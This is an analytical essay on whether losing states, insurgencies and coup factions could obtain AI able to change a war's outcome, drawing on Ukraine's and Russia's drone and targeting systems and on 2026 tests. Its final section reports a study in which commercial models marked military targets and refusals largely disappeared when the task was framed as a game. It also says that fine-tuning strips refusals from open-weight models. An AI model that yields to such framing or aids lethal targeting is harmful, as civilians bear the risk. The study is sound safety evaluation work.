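# Whether desperate actors could obtain AI capable enough to change a war's outcome

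## Who counts as desperate, and what they would need from AI

A desperate actor is a regime, an insurgent group or a coup faction that expects ruin unless its fortunes change soon. Such actors take risks that others refuse, such as a last offensive, an untested weapon, or a second war to escape the consequences of the first, and they might now try AI too. Researchers who study AI risk worry that actors with nothing left to lose may use a system that a more secure government would test first. This worry matters only if desperate actors can obtain AI strong enough to affect a war, and nobody has settled whether they can.

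The question could come up in many wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the highest since the series began in 1946. They argue that small wars, civil wars and proxy wars could make it more likely that people lose control of an advanced AI system, because war shortens deadlines, weakens the institutions that would supervise the system and makes its failures harder to spot. Every pathway they describe depends on weaker actors getting AI capable enough to matter, and they do not try to forecast when that will happen.

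### Why a losing leader takes the long shot

*Rationalist explanations for war* (2009), an article by the political scientist James Fearon first published in 1995, argues that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both states would prefer to the losses and risks of war. A losing side would therefore seem to have reason to settle. Suppose one side would on average win 70% of a disputed province by fighting, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the province in the war. Any split that gives the first side between 60% and 80% leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon argues that states can still fail to agree because they hide what they know about their own strength or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. His argument treats each state as a single decision-maker, though leaders also have their own stakes in a war.

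*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines why a public has trouble making its chief executive act as it wishes in a foreign intervention, when the executive knows far more about the matter than it does. The public can threaten to remove a leader who does badly, but the threat has little effect on a leader who already expects removal. Such a leader gambles for resurrection, taking a long-shot risk because he would lose everything even in an ordinary defeat.

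Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100 and losing it at 0, whether he loses it by signing a bad peace or by fighting until the capital falls. If he has a 10% chance of victory, fighting on is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 to him and settling is worth 0, so he fights. He would make the same choice with a 1% chance. He bears none of the harm to his country, which would do better to settle. Say a bad peace does the country 20 units of harm, and total defeat does 100 in dead and ruined cities. Even if victory did no harm, fighting on with a 10% chance of winning would do 90 on average, compared with 20 for the peace.

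More generally, let *p* be the chance of victory, and let *V*, *D* and *S* be what victory, total defeat and settlement are worth to the leader. He fights on when *p* is greater than (*S* − *D*) / (*V* − *D*). If settlement and total defeat are equally bad for him, the fraction is zero, so he fights on with any chance of victory. Different values can change his choice. If he is offered a safe exile worth 15, he settles, because fighting on is worth only 10. If settlement instead means prison and total defeat means execution, so that *D* falls to −20, he needs a better than one-in-six chance of victory to fight on, which he doesn't have, so he settles.

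So a leader who is losing a war becomes desperate only if a moderate defeat would be about as bad for him as a total one. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) records the fates of 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of the leaders who left office by their country's normal rules, 92% retired safely. Of those who fell to coups, revolts, assassins or foreign armies, 20% escaped punishment, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% lost their lives. Defeat in a war or an international crisis raised the risk of a forcible exit and had no clear effect on the risk of an ordinary one. The odds also vary by region. In Sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War, more than one in three rulers who lost power ended up in exile, in jail or dead, according to Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016). That article argues for giving despots an easy way out, which in the terms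 above means raising *S*.

By these figures, a leader who expects to lose the next election can look forward to a quiet retirement, which a lost war would put at risk. A leader who already expects a coup has little left to lose. Goemans gives Idi Amin of Uganda as an example. In 1978, with the economy in steep decline, Amin purged his inner circle. After his vice-president was in a suspicious car accident, army units loyal to the vice-president revolted. Survivors fled into Tanzania, Amin sent soldiers after them, and the resulting war ended his rule the following year.

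In his earlier book *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that the regimes that fight on in a losing war are neither democracies nor dictatorships but mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power while much of the population has no say. Democracies tend to quit to appease their voters, he argued, and dictatorships quit to keep internal enemies from overthrowing them. He used this to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War when they knew they were losing. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which a leader who has to keep the loyalty of part of his backers will, under some conditions, choose a risky war even though nobody is misinformed. Such a choice therefore need not depend on the leader's temperament.

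An untrusted AI system can be the same kind of gamble. If it raises the leader's chance of victory from 10% to 20%, it doubles the value of fighting on for him, and the chance that it later does terrible harm to people far from the war doesn't reduce that value. But he cares a great deal about the chance that it shells his own army. Kempkey and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, noting that war may make commanders warier of unpredictable systems because a failure at the front can be devastating. Desperation makes an actor disregard harm that falls on others or comes after he would have been dead anyway, but he still wants a weapon that works.

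### A regime, an insurgency and a coup faction

What these actors could do with AI depends on the resources they have when they become desperate. A losing regime still controls a state, so it can tax, conscript engineers, seize a data centre, ask an ally for help, and draw on years of its own military records. But its enemy knows where its power stations and ministries are, and has probably been bombing some of them.

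An insurgency has little fixed infrastructure, which protects it but limits the computing power it can use. Fighters who move every few nights can carry phones, laptops and drones, but not a room full of servers, and a building in rebel territory that draws a lot of electricity attracts attention. To run AI too large for the devices they carry, they depend on computers elsewhere or on a patron, a stronger state that supplies arms, technology or intelligence to a client at war.

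Coup plotters are unusual among desperate actors because they may belong to a well-equipped army. They have only days or hours to act, but they have inside access, such as a garrison, a signals unit or a password. Their desperation can also result from a lost war. Goemans points out that defeat often brings a reorganisation of the army in which officers who performed poorly can expect their careers to end, and that a peace treaty may shrink the forces further. Officers can hold off these changes with a coup, which he describes as their own gamble for resurrection. He cites the fall of Bolivian presidents over the Chaco War with Paraguay and of the Greek king Constantine I after a disastrous war with Turkey.

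### What there is to get hold of

Some military AI is small, such as a program on a drone that recognises a vehicle. The harder questions concern large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to get answers or actions is called inference, and takes far less computing than training it did. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does, for instance to teach it about a particular army's equipment or to stop it from refusing certain requests.

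A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Its developer usually keeps the weights and sells hosted access, which means the customer sends requests to computers owned by someone else, who can cut off that access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter, and its publisher cannot recall downloaded copies. The capability gap is the distance between the AI an actor can use and the best in existence, which can be measured in months or in tasks that the actor's system cannot do.

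Many current models can work as agents, using tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching a network for a weak point and then breaking in. Agents increase the safety concern because they act as well as advise. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its users or developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Kempkey and colleagues count the July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a recent incident of this kind. The breach arose during an OpenAI model evaluation.

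### How much AI would be enough

War-changing AI is AI that turns an expected defeat into a tolerable settlement or a victory. Whether it can do this depends mostly on what the enemy has. A program that identifies tanks from the air might save a side whose enemy has nothing like it, but do very little if the enemy has the same program and better jammers. The level of ability needed rises whenever the enemy buys something new, so a model released last month could fail against an advanced enemy even though an older one would be enough against a poorly equipped enemy.

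A better settlement counts as a change in the war's outcome because most wars end in bargains, and the terms depend on what each side expects to get by fighting on. In the example of the disputed province, a side that raises its expected share from 30% to 45% can hold out for a much better peace before it has won anything on the battlefield. That may be enough for a regime that would not survive the worse terms.

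Desperate actors will also gamble on AI that falls short of this, if they believe in it. Kempkey and colleagues give belief a large part in their argument: leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage have a reason to rush it into use whether or not the expectation is sound. Belief is enough to make them deploy it. To change the outcome, an actor has to meet four conditions:

1. It must get the system, by download, theft, gift or inside access.
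2. It must run it, with its own chips, power and staff or on a host's computers that stay open to it.
3. It must fit it to its forces, so that the output reaches a drone, a gun crew or a commander who acts on it.
4. It must do all of this before the war is decided.

An actor must meet all four conditions, but some kinds of access meet several together. Success would look unlikely if the conditions were independent: with an even chance of meeting each, an actor would meet all four one time in sixteen. A patron that sends a working system and people to operate it takes care of the first three. Hosted access covers getting and running the system for as long as the access lasts. A thief who steals a file of weights has met only the first condition. Coup plotters have so little time that they could hardly install or adapt anything, so their best hope is a system that the state already has running.

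One view is that desperate actors rarely have strong AI. People lose wars partly because they are poor, isolated and short of skilled staff, and the same shortages make it hard for them to get a large model. Sanctions can close their accounts, air strikes can cut their power, and their engineers may leave. Violent groups have also done little with the AI they could already get. Kempkey and colleagues cite a September 2025 review by David Wells, who found terrorist use of generative AI "largely ad hoc and experimental". In the public cases, AI did not appear to supply any capability that would have been hard to get by other means. This evidence is useful, but it is a year old in a fast-moving field, and it concerns terrorist cells rather than armies. People who hold this view often add that weak AI in reckless hands is a smaller danger, but that is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

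The opposing view is that access is widening fast enough for desperate actors to obtain capable AI. Sanctions do little to stop the spread of a file that anyone can copy, and patrons have their own reasons to test new systems in a client's war. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge, including lessons from Ukraine. They also show how quickly armed groups can adopt a cheap tool. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. But they report that such groups have so far gained only human skills from war zones, not AI knowledge. The cartel figures are therefore relevant to the third condition, fitting a tool to one's forces, but are weak evidence about who can get or run a large model.

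Holders of either view could accept that the very best models will stay out of reach for most losing sides. They would still disagree about whether a losing side needs the best model, and whether it would last long enough to get one that could help. A model released next spring can't help a regime that falls this winter. But Kempkey and colleagues also point to research suggesting that civil wars are lasting longer, and to the war in Ukraine, which has lasted longer than most people predicted. A side that can keep fighting for three or four years may see several generations of downloadable models released in that time.

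## Ukraine: a weaker side adopts AI during a war for survival

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of an outmatched state adopting AI while its survival was in doubt. Ukraine has fought a larger army since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it is short of soldiers. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officers and arms makers. The Ukrainian interviewees repeatedly described the aim of replacing people in direct combat with machines.

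Ukraine has not been reckless in adopting military AI. Its army resisted digital maps for years, its developers test new models on footage they kept out of the training data, and a person still picks the target for most of its short-range drones. Ukraine is therefore weak evidence about what happens when desperate people trust a dangerous system, but much better evidence about how fast a weaker side can get AI to its soldiers and how much it gains by doing so. Nearly all of this AI consists of small programs that each do one job, such as recognising a tank.

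### Delta and Palantir: finding targets and sharing them

Ukrainian units share what they know about the enemy through software called Delta. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and scouts' reports onto one digital map, which a commander can open on a laptop or phone. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a regiment using it from an underground command post. On one drone's video feed, a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on the map of every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed. The officer then sent the location and the video of the attack to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

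Ukraine uses AI mostly to spot Russian forces. The Avengers software began in 2022 with volunteers who collected video from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled the Russian vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the front settled, and few vehicles drove past the cameras. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which the same tank might fill the screen or be a few blurred pixels. According to CSIS, the team wrote common rules for labelling, got volunteers and companies to do much of the work, and kept a separate test set that included tanks under camouflage and anti-drone nets. It also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. A related program, Vezha, ranks live video by how much is happening in it, so that analysts spend less time watching empty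 fields.

The numbers here come from the Ukrainian government. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is an American plan to link all US forces' data) cites the defence ministry's figure that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in September 2024. A year later, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025), officials put the average detection time at 2.2 seconds and the accuracy at 70%, which leaves many mistakes for the duty officers to catch.

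The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. These monthly totals don't measure AI's contribution, because they combine strikes made with and without AI and include Russian drones that Ukraine shot down. Some of the increase may also come from better record-keeping, since units earn rewards for the hits they log and the ministry replaced paper forms with digital ones early in the year.

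Soldiers notice the difference in speed. An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it once took at least 20 minutes from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery round, and now takes three to five. This is one man's recollection, but it's plausible because the old method was a chain of radio calls. The shared map would have removed most of that delay even without AI.

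Ukraine uses similar methods on sound. Zvook, a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres, distinguishes the sound of drones and cruise missiles from that of cars and birds. Each station costs around $500. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% and says that detections usually reach Delta within 12 seconds. Crews can therefore leave many radars off until the microphones detect something, which hides the radars from Russian attack. When Russia brings in a new drone, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the model.

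Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has worked with Ukraine since June 2022. In May 2026, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said this work had produced a system that analyses Russian air strikes in detail and AI tools for processing intelligence, and had brought AI into the planning of strikes deep inside Russia (LB.ua, 2026). It's hard to tell how much of Ukraine's targeting depends on the company, though the Delta system is Ukrainian. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that its software does most of the targeting, and razomua.media's *Palantir in Kyiv* notes that independent verification is limited. But Karp told Litnarovych (2026), in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, that Ukrainian engineers and soldiers had largely shaped the targeting system and that Palantir had supported parts of it.

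The closest thing in this war to the large general models behind chatbots is SPECTR, an assistant that answers commanders' questions from the data in Delta. It arrived late, so any help AI gave Ukraine before then came without such a system. The head of the ministry's AI centre showed it to Méheut and Konovalova in August 2026. By October several units were testing it, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, and its makers want it to predict Russian moves and propose options.

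### Guidance after jamming cuts the link

Most Ukrainian strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a working radio link, which tends to fail near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also obstruct the signal, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

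The fix is to let a small computer on the drone fly the final approach. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

1. Before the mission the pilot enters a PIN. Without it, someone who captures the drone can't use its targeting.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches a readout of signal quality. If jamming starts, he switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone.
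3. He finds a target on the video and locks on.
4. The computer steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the aim towards a weak spot.

A competing product from the company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100 and combines two algorithms, one to track the target in the picture and one to fly the drone. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a test pilot locks onto an old car on a dirt road and lets go of the control stick, and the drone follows the car by itself. The computer takes over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer.

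The most quoted claim about AI in this war is that AI guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS got these figures from interviews with military organisations and companies. Several interviewees agreed on them, but some make or buy the product, and nobody ran a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the module. The baseline is also uncertain. *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* (Hunder, Reuters, 2024) quotes an official who put the usual rate at 30–50%, with 10% for some new pilots, and predicted about 80% with AI. Against a baseline of 40%, AI would double the hit rate instead of quadrupling it. A hit here means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

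But even a much smaller improvement would justify the purchase. At a 15% hit rate, a crew needs almost seven drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs between one and two. One drone with the module therefore gets as many hits on average as five without it, so the module lowers the cost per hit as long as it costs less than four drones. If it only doubled the hit rate, it would still pay for itself at any price below that of one drone. So Ukraine had good reason to buy these modules without waiting for a proper measurement.

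Not all soldiers have been impressed. A pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade described the AI targeting that his unit had tried as "still raw, unfinished tech" and told Euromaidan Press that it lost track of vehicles on uneven ground. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that follows the war, titled its assessment of both armies *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

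Adoption was tiny at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The real share was probably higher, since one Ukrainian firm, NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that it alone had sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software to drone makers. In early 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share. Its authorities estimate that the country made about 4.5 million drones in 2025, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026), but that figure includes drones both with and without AI. Large-scale use of AI began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones, according to Trench Art, a site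 that covers the war.

The longer-range weapons leave less for a person to do. Crews launch the Hornet, a strike drone with a range of more than 200 km, towards a rough area, and its software then finds and attacks military vehicles. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence company Janes, says its makers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). An anonymous defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, most of them with AI guidance. If this is right, Ukraine launched more than 5,000 AI-guided Hornets in those three months, whereas in 2024 it had set out to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all kinds.

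Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, so drones that fly as far as Russian refineries navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures of roads and rivers. When CSIS did its interviews, pilots still flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, the best-known drone of this type, mostly by hand. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the ministry was describing software that handles the final approach.

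### Drone groups that share out an attack

Drone swarms get a lot of attention but have so far done much less than terminal guidance. The main Ukrainian developer, Swarmer, makes software that lets drones coordinate after an operator has marked an area and authorised an attack. According to The Decoder, in a typical mission a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. The drones' software determines which of the two attacks and when. If one drone fails, another takes over its task.

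Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that soldiers had used the software in more than 70,000 operations and that it cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. A month later the figure was 82,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). These numbers come from the vendor and were published around the time it was raising money. It is also unclear from the mission counts how often several drones made a joint decision, rather than one person flying a few drones with software support. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes the operations as small and notes that early missions overloaded the network.

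Smaller crews may turn out to be the main benefit. An army short of soldiers gains a lot if three people can do what nine did before, even if the drones never fly in groups larger than three.

### What made it possible, and how long it took

| Step | First version | Wider use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Volunteers' digital map, 2016 | Spread after the 2022 invasion; official adoption in August 2024 | CSIS |
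| Automatic spotting in video | 2022 | About 12,000 detections a week by September 2024 | CSIS |
| Guidance on short-range drones | In development by mid-2023 | Large scale from 2025 | Institute for the Study of War, Trench Art |
| Coordinated drone groups | Swarmer founded in May 2023 | Regular but small-scale use by September 2025 | Euromaidan Press, Straight Arrow News |

Most of these steps took about two years from early work to regular use. Delta took far longer, mainly because the army was slow to adopt it. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the volunteer group that built it, told Méheut and Konovalova that the army clung to paper maps and radios for years. In 2022, when Kyiv was nearly encircled, he used Delta there to show counterattacking troops where the Russian columns were weak, and its use spread after that.

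Some later steps went faster because Ukraine only had to add software to drones it already flew. In August 2025, it began sending piloted interceptor drones against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. AI-assisted interceptions started that November, but there had been only dozens by June 2026, as Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times.

Ukraine had advantages that many losing sides lack, including a civilian technology industry whose people wanted to help. The founder of The Fourth Law had run a pet-camera company, and the firm that wrote Zvook's sound recognition had been making artificial voices for Hollywood. The modules use cheap chips and freely available code, including an open-source autopilot, so neither price nor licensing held developers back. Training on the new systems takes between half an hour and a day. Hardware was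 harder to get, because China banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine.

Ukraine's most unusual asset is the millions of hours of drone video the war has produced. No other country has this data, and Ukraine controls who may train on it. Developers who pass a security check can use Brave1 Dataroom, a protected environment on Palantir's software that holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. Fedorov says that more than 100 companies are training over 80 models there. Foreign companies also want access. Enabled Intelligence, for example, plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*. A regime in its first month of war would have no comparable data to offer or to train on.

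Ukraine also depended on foreign help. Honchar says that NATO financed the early work on Delta. American funds provided $15 million of the $17.9 million that Swarmer had raised by late 2025. Delta's servers are abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them, and soldiers connect to them through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine uses allied intelligence to plan routes for its long-range drones, and the United States paused its share of that intelligence in 2025.

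Of the four conditions in the previous section, getting the AI was the easy one for Ukraine. Fitting it to the army took years of labelling data, testing, complaints from the front and arguments with generals. Ukraine had those years because it survived the first weeks of the war largely without AI. An insurgency about to lose its last town could buy the same $100 module, but it would still have to do the work that Ukraine had ahead of it in 2023.

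### Russia's systems and countermeasures

Russia, the stronger side, has adopted much the same technology. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the development of the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages and that originally cost about $300. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024. The government then paid for mass production, and every variant now in mass production has basic machine vision that keeps the drone on target if the signal drops. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

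Sanctions have not stopped Russia from adopting AI. CSIS examined a list of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies accounted for 57% of the processors. Russian developers adapt open-weight models from American, French and Chinese companies instead of building large models from scratch.

Russia has also gone further than Ukraine in removing people from targeting decisions. Its V2U drone searches for and selects targets with an onboard image-recognition program. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in the summer of 2025, but those from that autumn had no communication equipment, so no operator could have called them off. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS judges that Russia has kept developing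 the system despite such casualties. Russia was the side advancing, so desperation cannot explain this, and the risk is not limited to losing sides. Jamming gave Russia a practical reason to remove the communication equipment, and it was evidently willing to accept the civilian deaths.

Analysts disagree about who is ahead. The Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov argues in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russia leads in AI-controlled drones, but Bondar told Méheut and Konovalova that Ukraine keeps an edge in the software that connects everything. They could both be right, since one is talking about drones and the other about software. Russia is also introducing Svod, its answer to Delta. Russia's defence minister said that troops had tested it in combat in 2025 and that all Russian force groupings would get it by September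 2026, according to www1.ru (2025). C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, was cautious about that schedule, but warned that the Russian army scales up quickly once it finds something that works.

Some of the best countermeasures involve no AI. A drone that unspools a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, and a human pilot can control it all the way to the target, though the cable adds weight and limits range. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes one Russian formation's plan, which allotted 560 drones a day to a single zone behind the front, 111 of them fibre-optic. Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake guns to fool recognition software, which forces developers to keep retraining it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says that Russia manipulates information in Delta so that Ukraine's partners see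 Russian advances that never happened, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*. If he's right, sharing one map across an entire army also lets the enemy spread false information through a single system.

### Whether it changed the war

By August 2026 Ukraine's drones had nearly halted Russian advances, and Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta gets part of the credit. That spring, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War cited Ukraine's use of technology in arguing that the war was "not a stalemate", because drones were pushing Russian supply bases farther from the front. In early December Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), also said the Russian advance was slowing. But he added that Russia was turning to long-range strikes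 on cities as a result, had put AI on some of the drones it uses for them, and wanted to do the same with cheap cruise missiles in 2027. The drones' target recognition still makes many errors.

Russia's drones have produced results too. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, a months-long campaign against Ukrainian supply lines likely enabled Russian advances towards Pokrovsk and later near Hulyaipole. That campaign relied on fibre-optic drones and glide bombs as well as Shahed-type drones, so its results can't be attributed to AI either.

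These judgements are all mostly about drones rather than AI. Drones have plainly transformed the war, but AI guided perhaps one in 200 of Ukraine's drones in 2024, so terminal guidance can't explain how the country survived the war's first three years. Delta is a better explanation, at least if Honchar's account of the defence of Kyiv is accurate, but in 2022 it was mainly a shared map. The case that AI mattered at the front is strongest from 2025 onwards, when AI guidance became common and spotting software processed tens of thousands of video streams a day. Russia's advance slowed around the same time, but the total number of drones also grew, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effect of having more drones.

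On this evidence, AI probably helped Ukraine slow a loss, but it did not give Ukraine a way to win. Russia matched the guidance systems within about a year after they came into wide use, and by some accounts sooner. Adopting them still mattered for Ukraine. The front may look much the same whether both sides hit with three drones in four or with one in seven, but Ukraine would have been in serious trouble if it had stayed at one in seven while Russia improved. The founder of The Fourth Law made roughly this argument to NPR, and it seems sound even though he sells the drones.

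Whether any of this counts as war-changing AI depends on the terms of a settlement, and none had been reached by early December 2026. If Ukraine gets terms it could not have got in 2023, its drones will be part of the reason, but nobody can yet measure how much of their contribution is due to AI.

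## How strong the AI must be: small models on drones and frontier models in tests

The AI that helped Ukraine consisted mostly of small programs, which a losing side can get far more easily than a frontier model. Whether small programs are enough depends on what is holding that side back, such as being unable to find the enemy or having run out of shells. Tests from 2026 covered systems of very different sizes and give a rough idea of which military tasks need a strong model.

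### A small model that picked its own target

In January 2026 a drone over a test range in Sweden found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The software came from Scaleout Systems, a start-up in Uppsala, and the drone from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone did all its computing on board, searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320.

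TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people still set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it, and that a pilot stood by but never had to take over. The test showed that the drone could manage without instructions, but not how it would cope with jamming, because the data link stayed up throughout.

Scaleout ran a separate test in arctic conditions, at −18°C, and described it in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The drone used YOLOv8 Nano, a small object-detection model, running on an Nvidia board that hobbyists can buy. It looked for a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, and no operator took part in the pursuit. The model processed each image in about 30 milliseconds, and the system's estimates of a target's position settled to within one or two metres of the true position.

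The company reported these results itself and gave no success rate. Heavy fog caused problems for the recognition model, and Scaleout expects camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles to make such a model less accurate until it is retrained. It isn't clear that a bigger model would fix this, since the remedy is retraining on new pictures. Ukraine's Avengers team also got better results from several small models than from one large one.

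Money was not much of an obstacle either. NATO's technology accelerator gave Scaleout's project €100,000. Weapons that find their own targets also predate today's AI. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy has attacked radars whose positions were unknown at launch. But a demonstration is still far from a weapon in service. When Tom's Hardware reported on Scaleout's tests, NATO had placed no orders and no army had used the system in combat.

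### A larger model that directed the mission

Scout AI, an American start-up, used a much larger model for planning. Jacobs describes a closed test in central California in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Someone entered an order, and the system carried it out without human intervention. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) turned the order into a plan and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and on drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck.

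Scout's larger system lets software decide less about the target than Scaleout's small one did. Scaleout's drone ranked the objects it found and picked one, while Scout's system takes orders that already identify the target. *An AI brain to control an army of robots* gives the example of an order to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield. How much a machine decides about whom to attack evidently doesn't depend on the size of its model.

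The large model's job was to turn a sentence into tasks for several machines. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, Scout says its software can control drones from different makers without replacing the code that keeps each one stable. If this works, it would suit a losing army that flies whatever drones it can buy, borrow or capture.

But the test did not include a smaller model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the mission needed 100 billion parameters. Ukraine's Swarmer software already divides attacks among a few drones. One staged strike on a truck is also weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who hides and jams signals. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably, and Scout expected at least another year of development before deployment, according to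 Jacobs.

The project was small by military standards. Scout had 34 people 18 months after its founding, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises 100M Series A funding*. Scout retrained existing general models for military work, which is much cheaper than building one from scratch. A regime with a few dozen good engineers might copy the approach, though an insurgency would struggle to raise $11 million, the value of Scout's defence contracts in its first year.

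### Commercial models that mark targets in pictures

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, asked whether general commercial models would do the same kind of recognition work. The study, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), had three parts:

- The researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They took pictures from almost 200 camera positions and asked models to mark military targets.
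- In a simulated drone survey, models reported whether people were visible. After a positive report, the researchers showed the model the aftermath of a strike.
- Models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

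Most models did as they were asked. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, when asked plainly, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot marked at least one target in the drone pictures in 79% of responses. The figure was 78% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 complied in 36% of responses, but this rose to 82% when the researchers said the task was a game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 6% to 92% with the same claim, according to an Albanian account of the study, *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. None of the requests set off an automatic filter.

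Vals AI counted any response that marked something and did not evaluate targeting accuracy, so a high score in this study doesn't show that a model is good at finding targets. GPT-6 Astra presumably scored low at first because it was trained to refuse, since it complied almost every time once it had an excuse. Refusals would be an even smaller obstacle for someone running an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can remove them.

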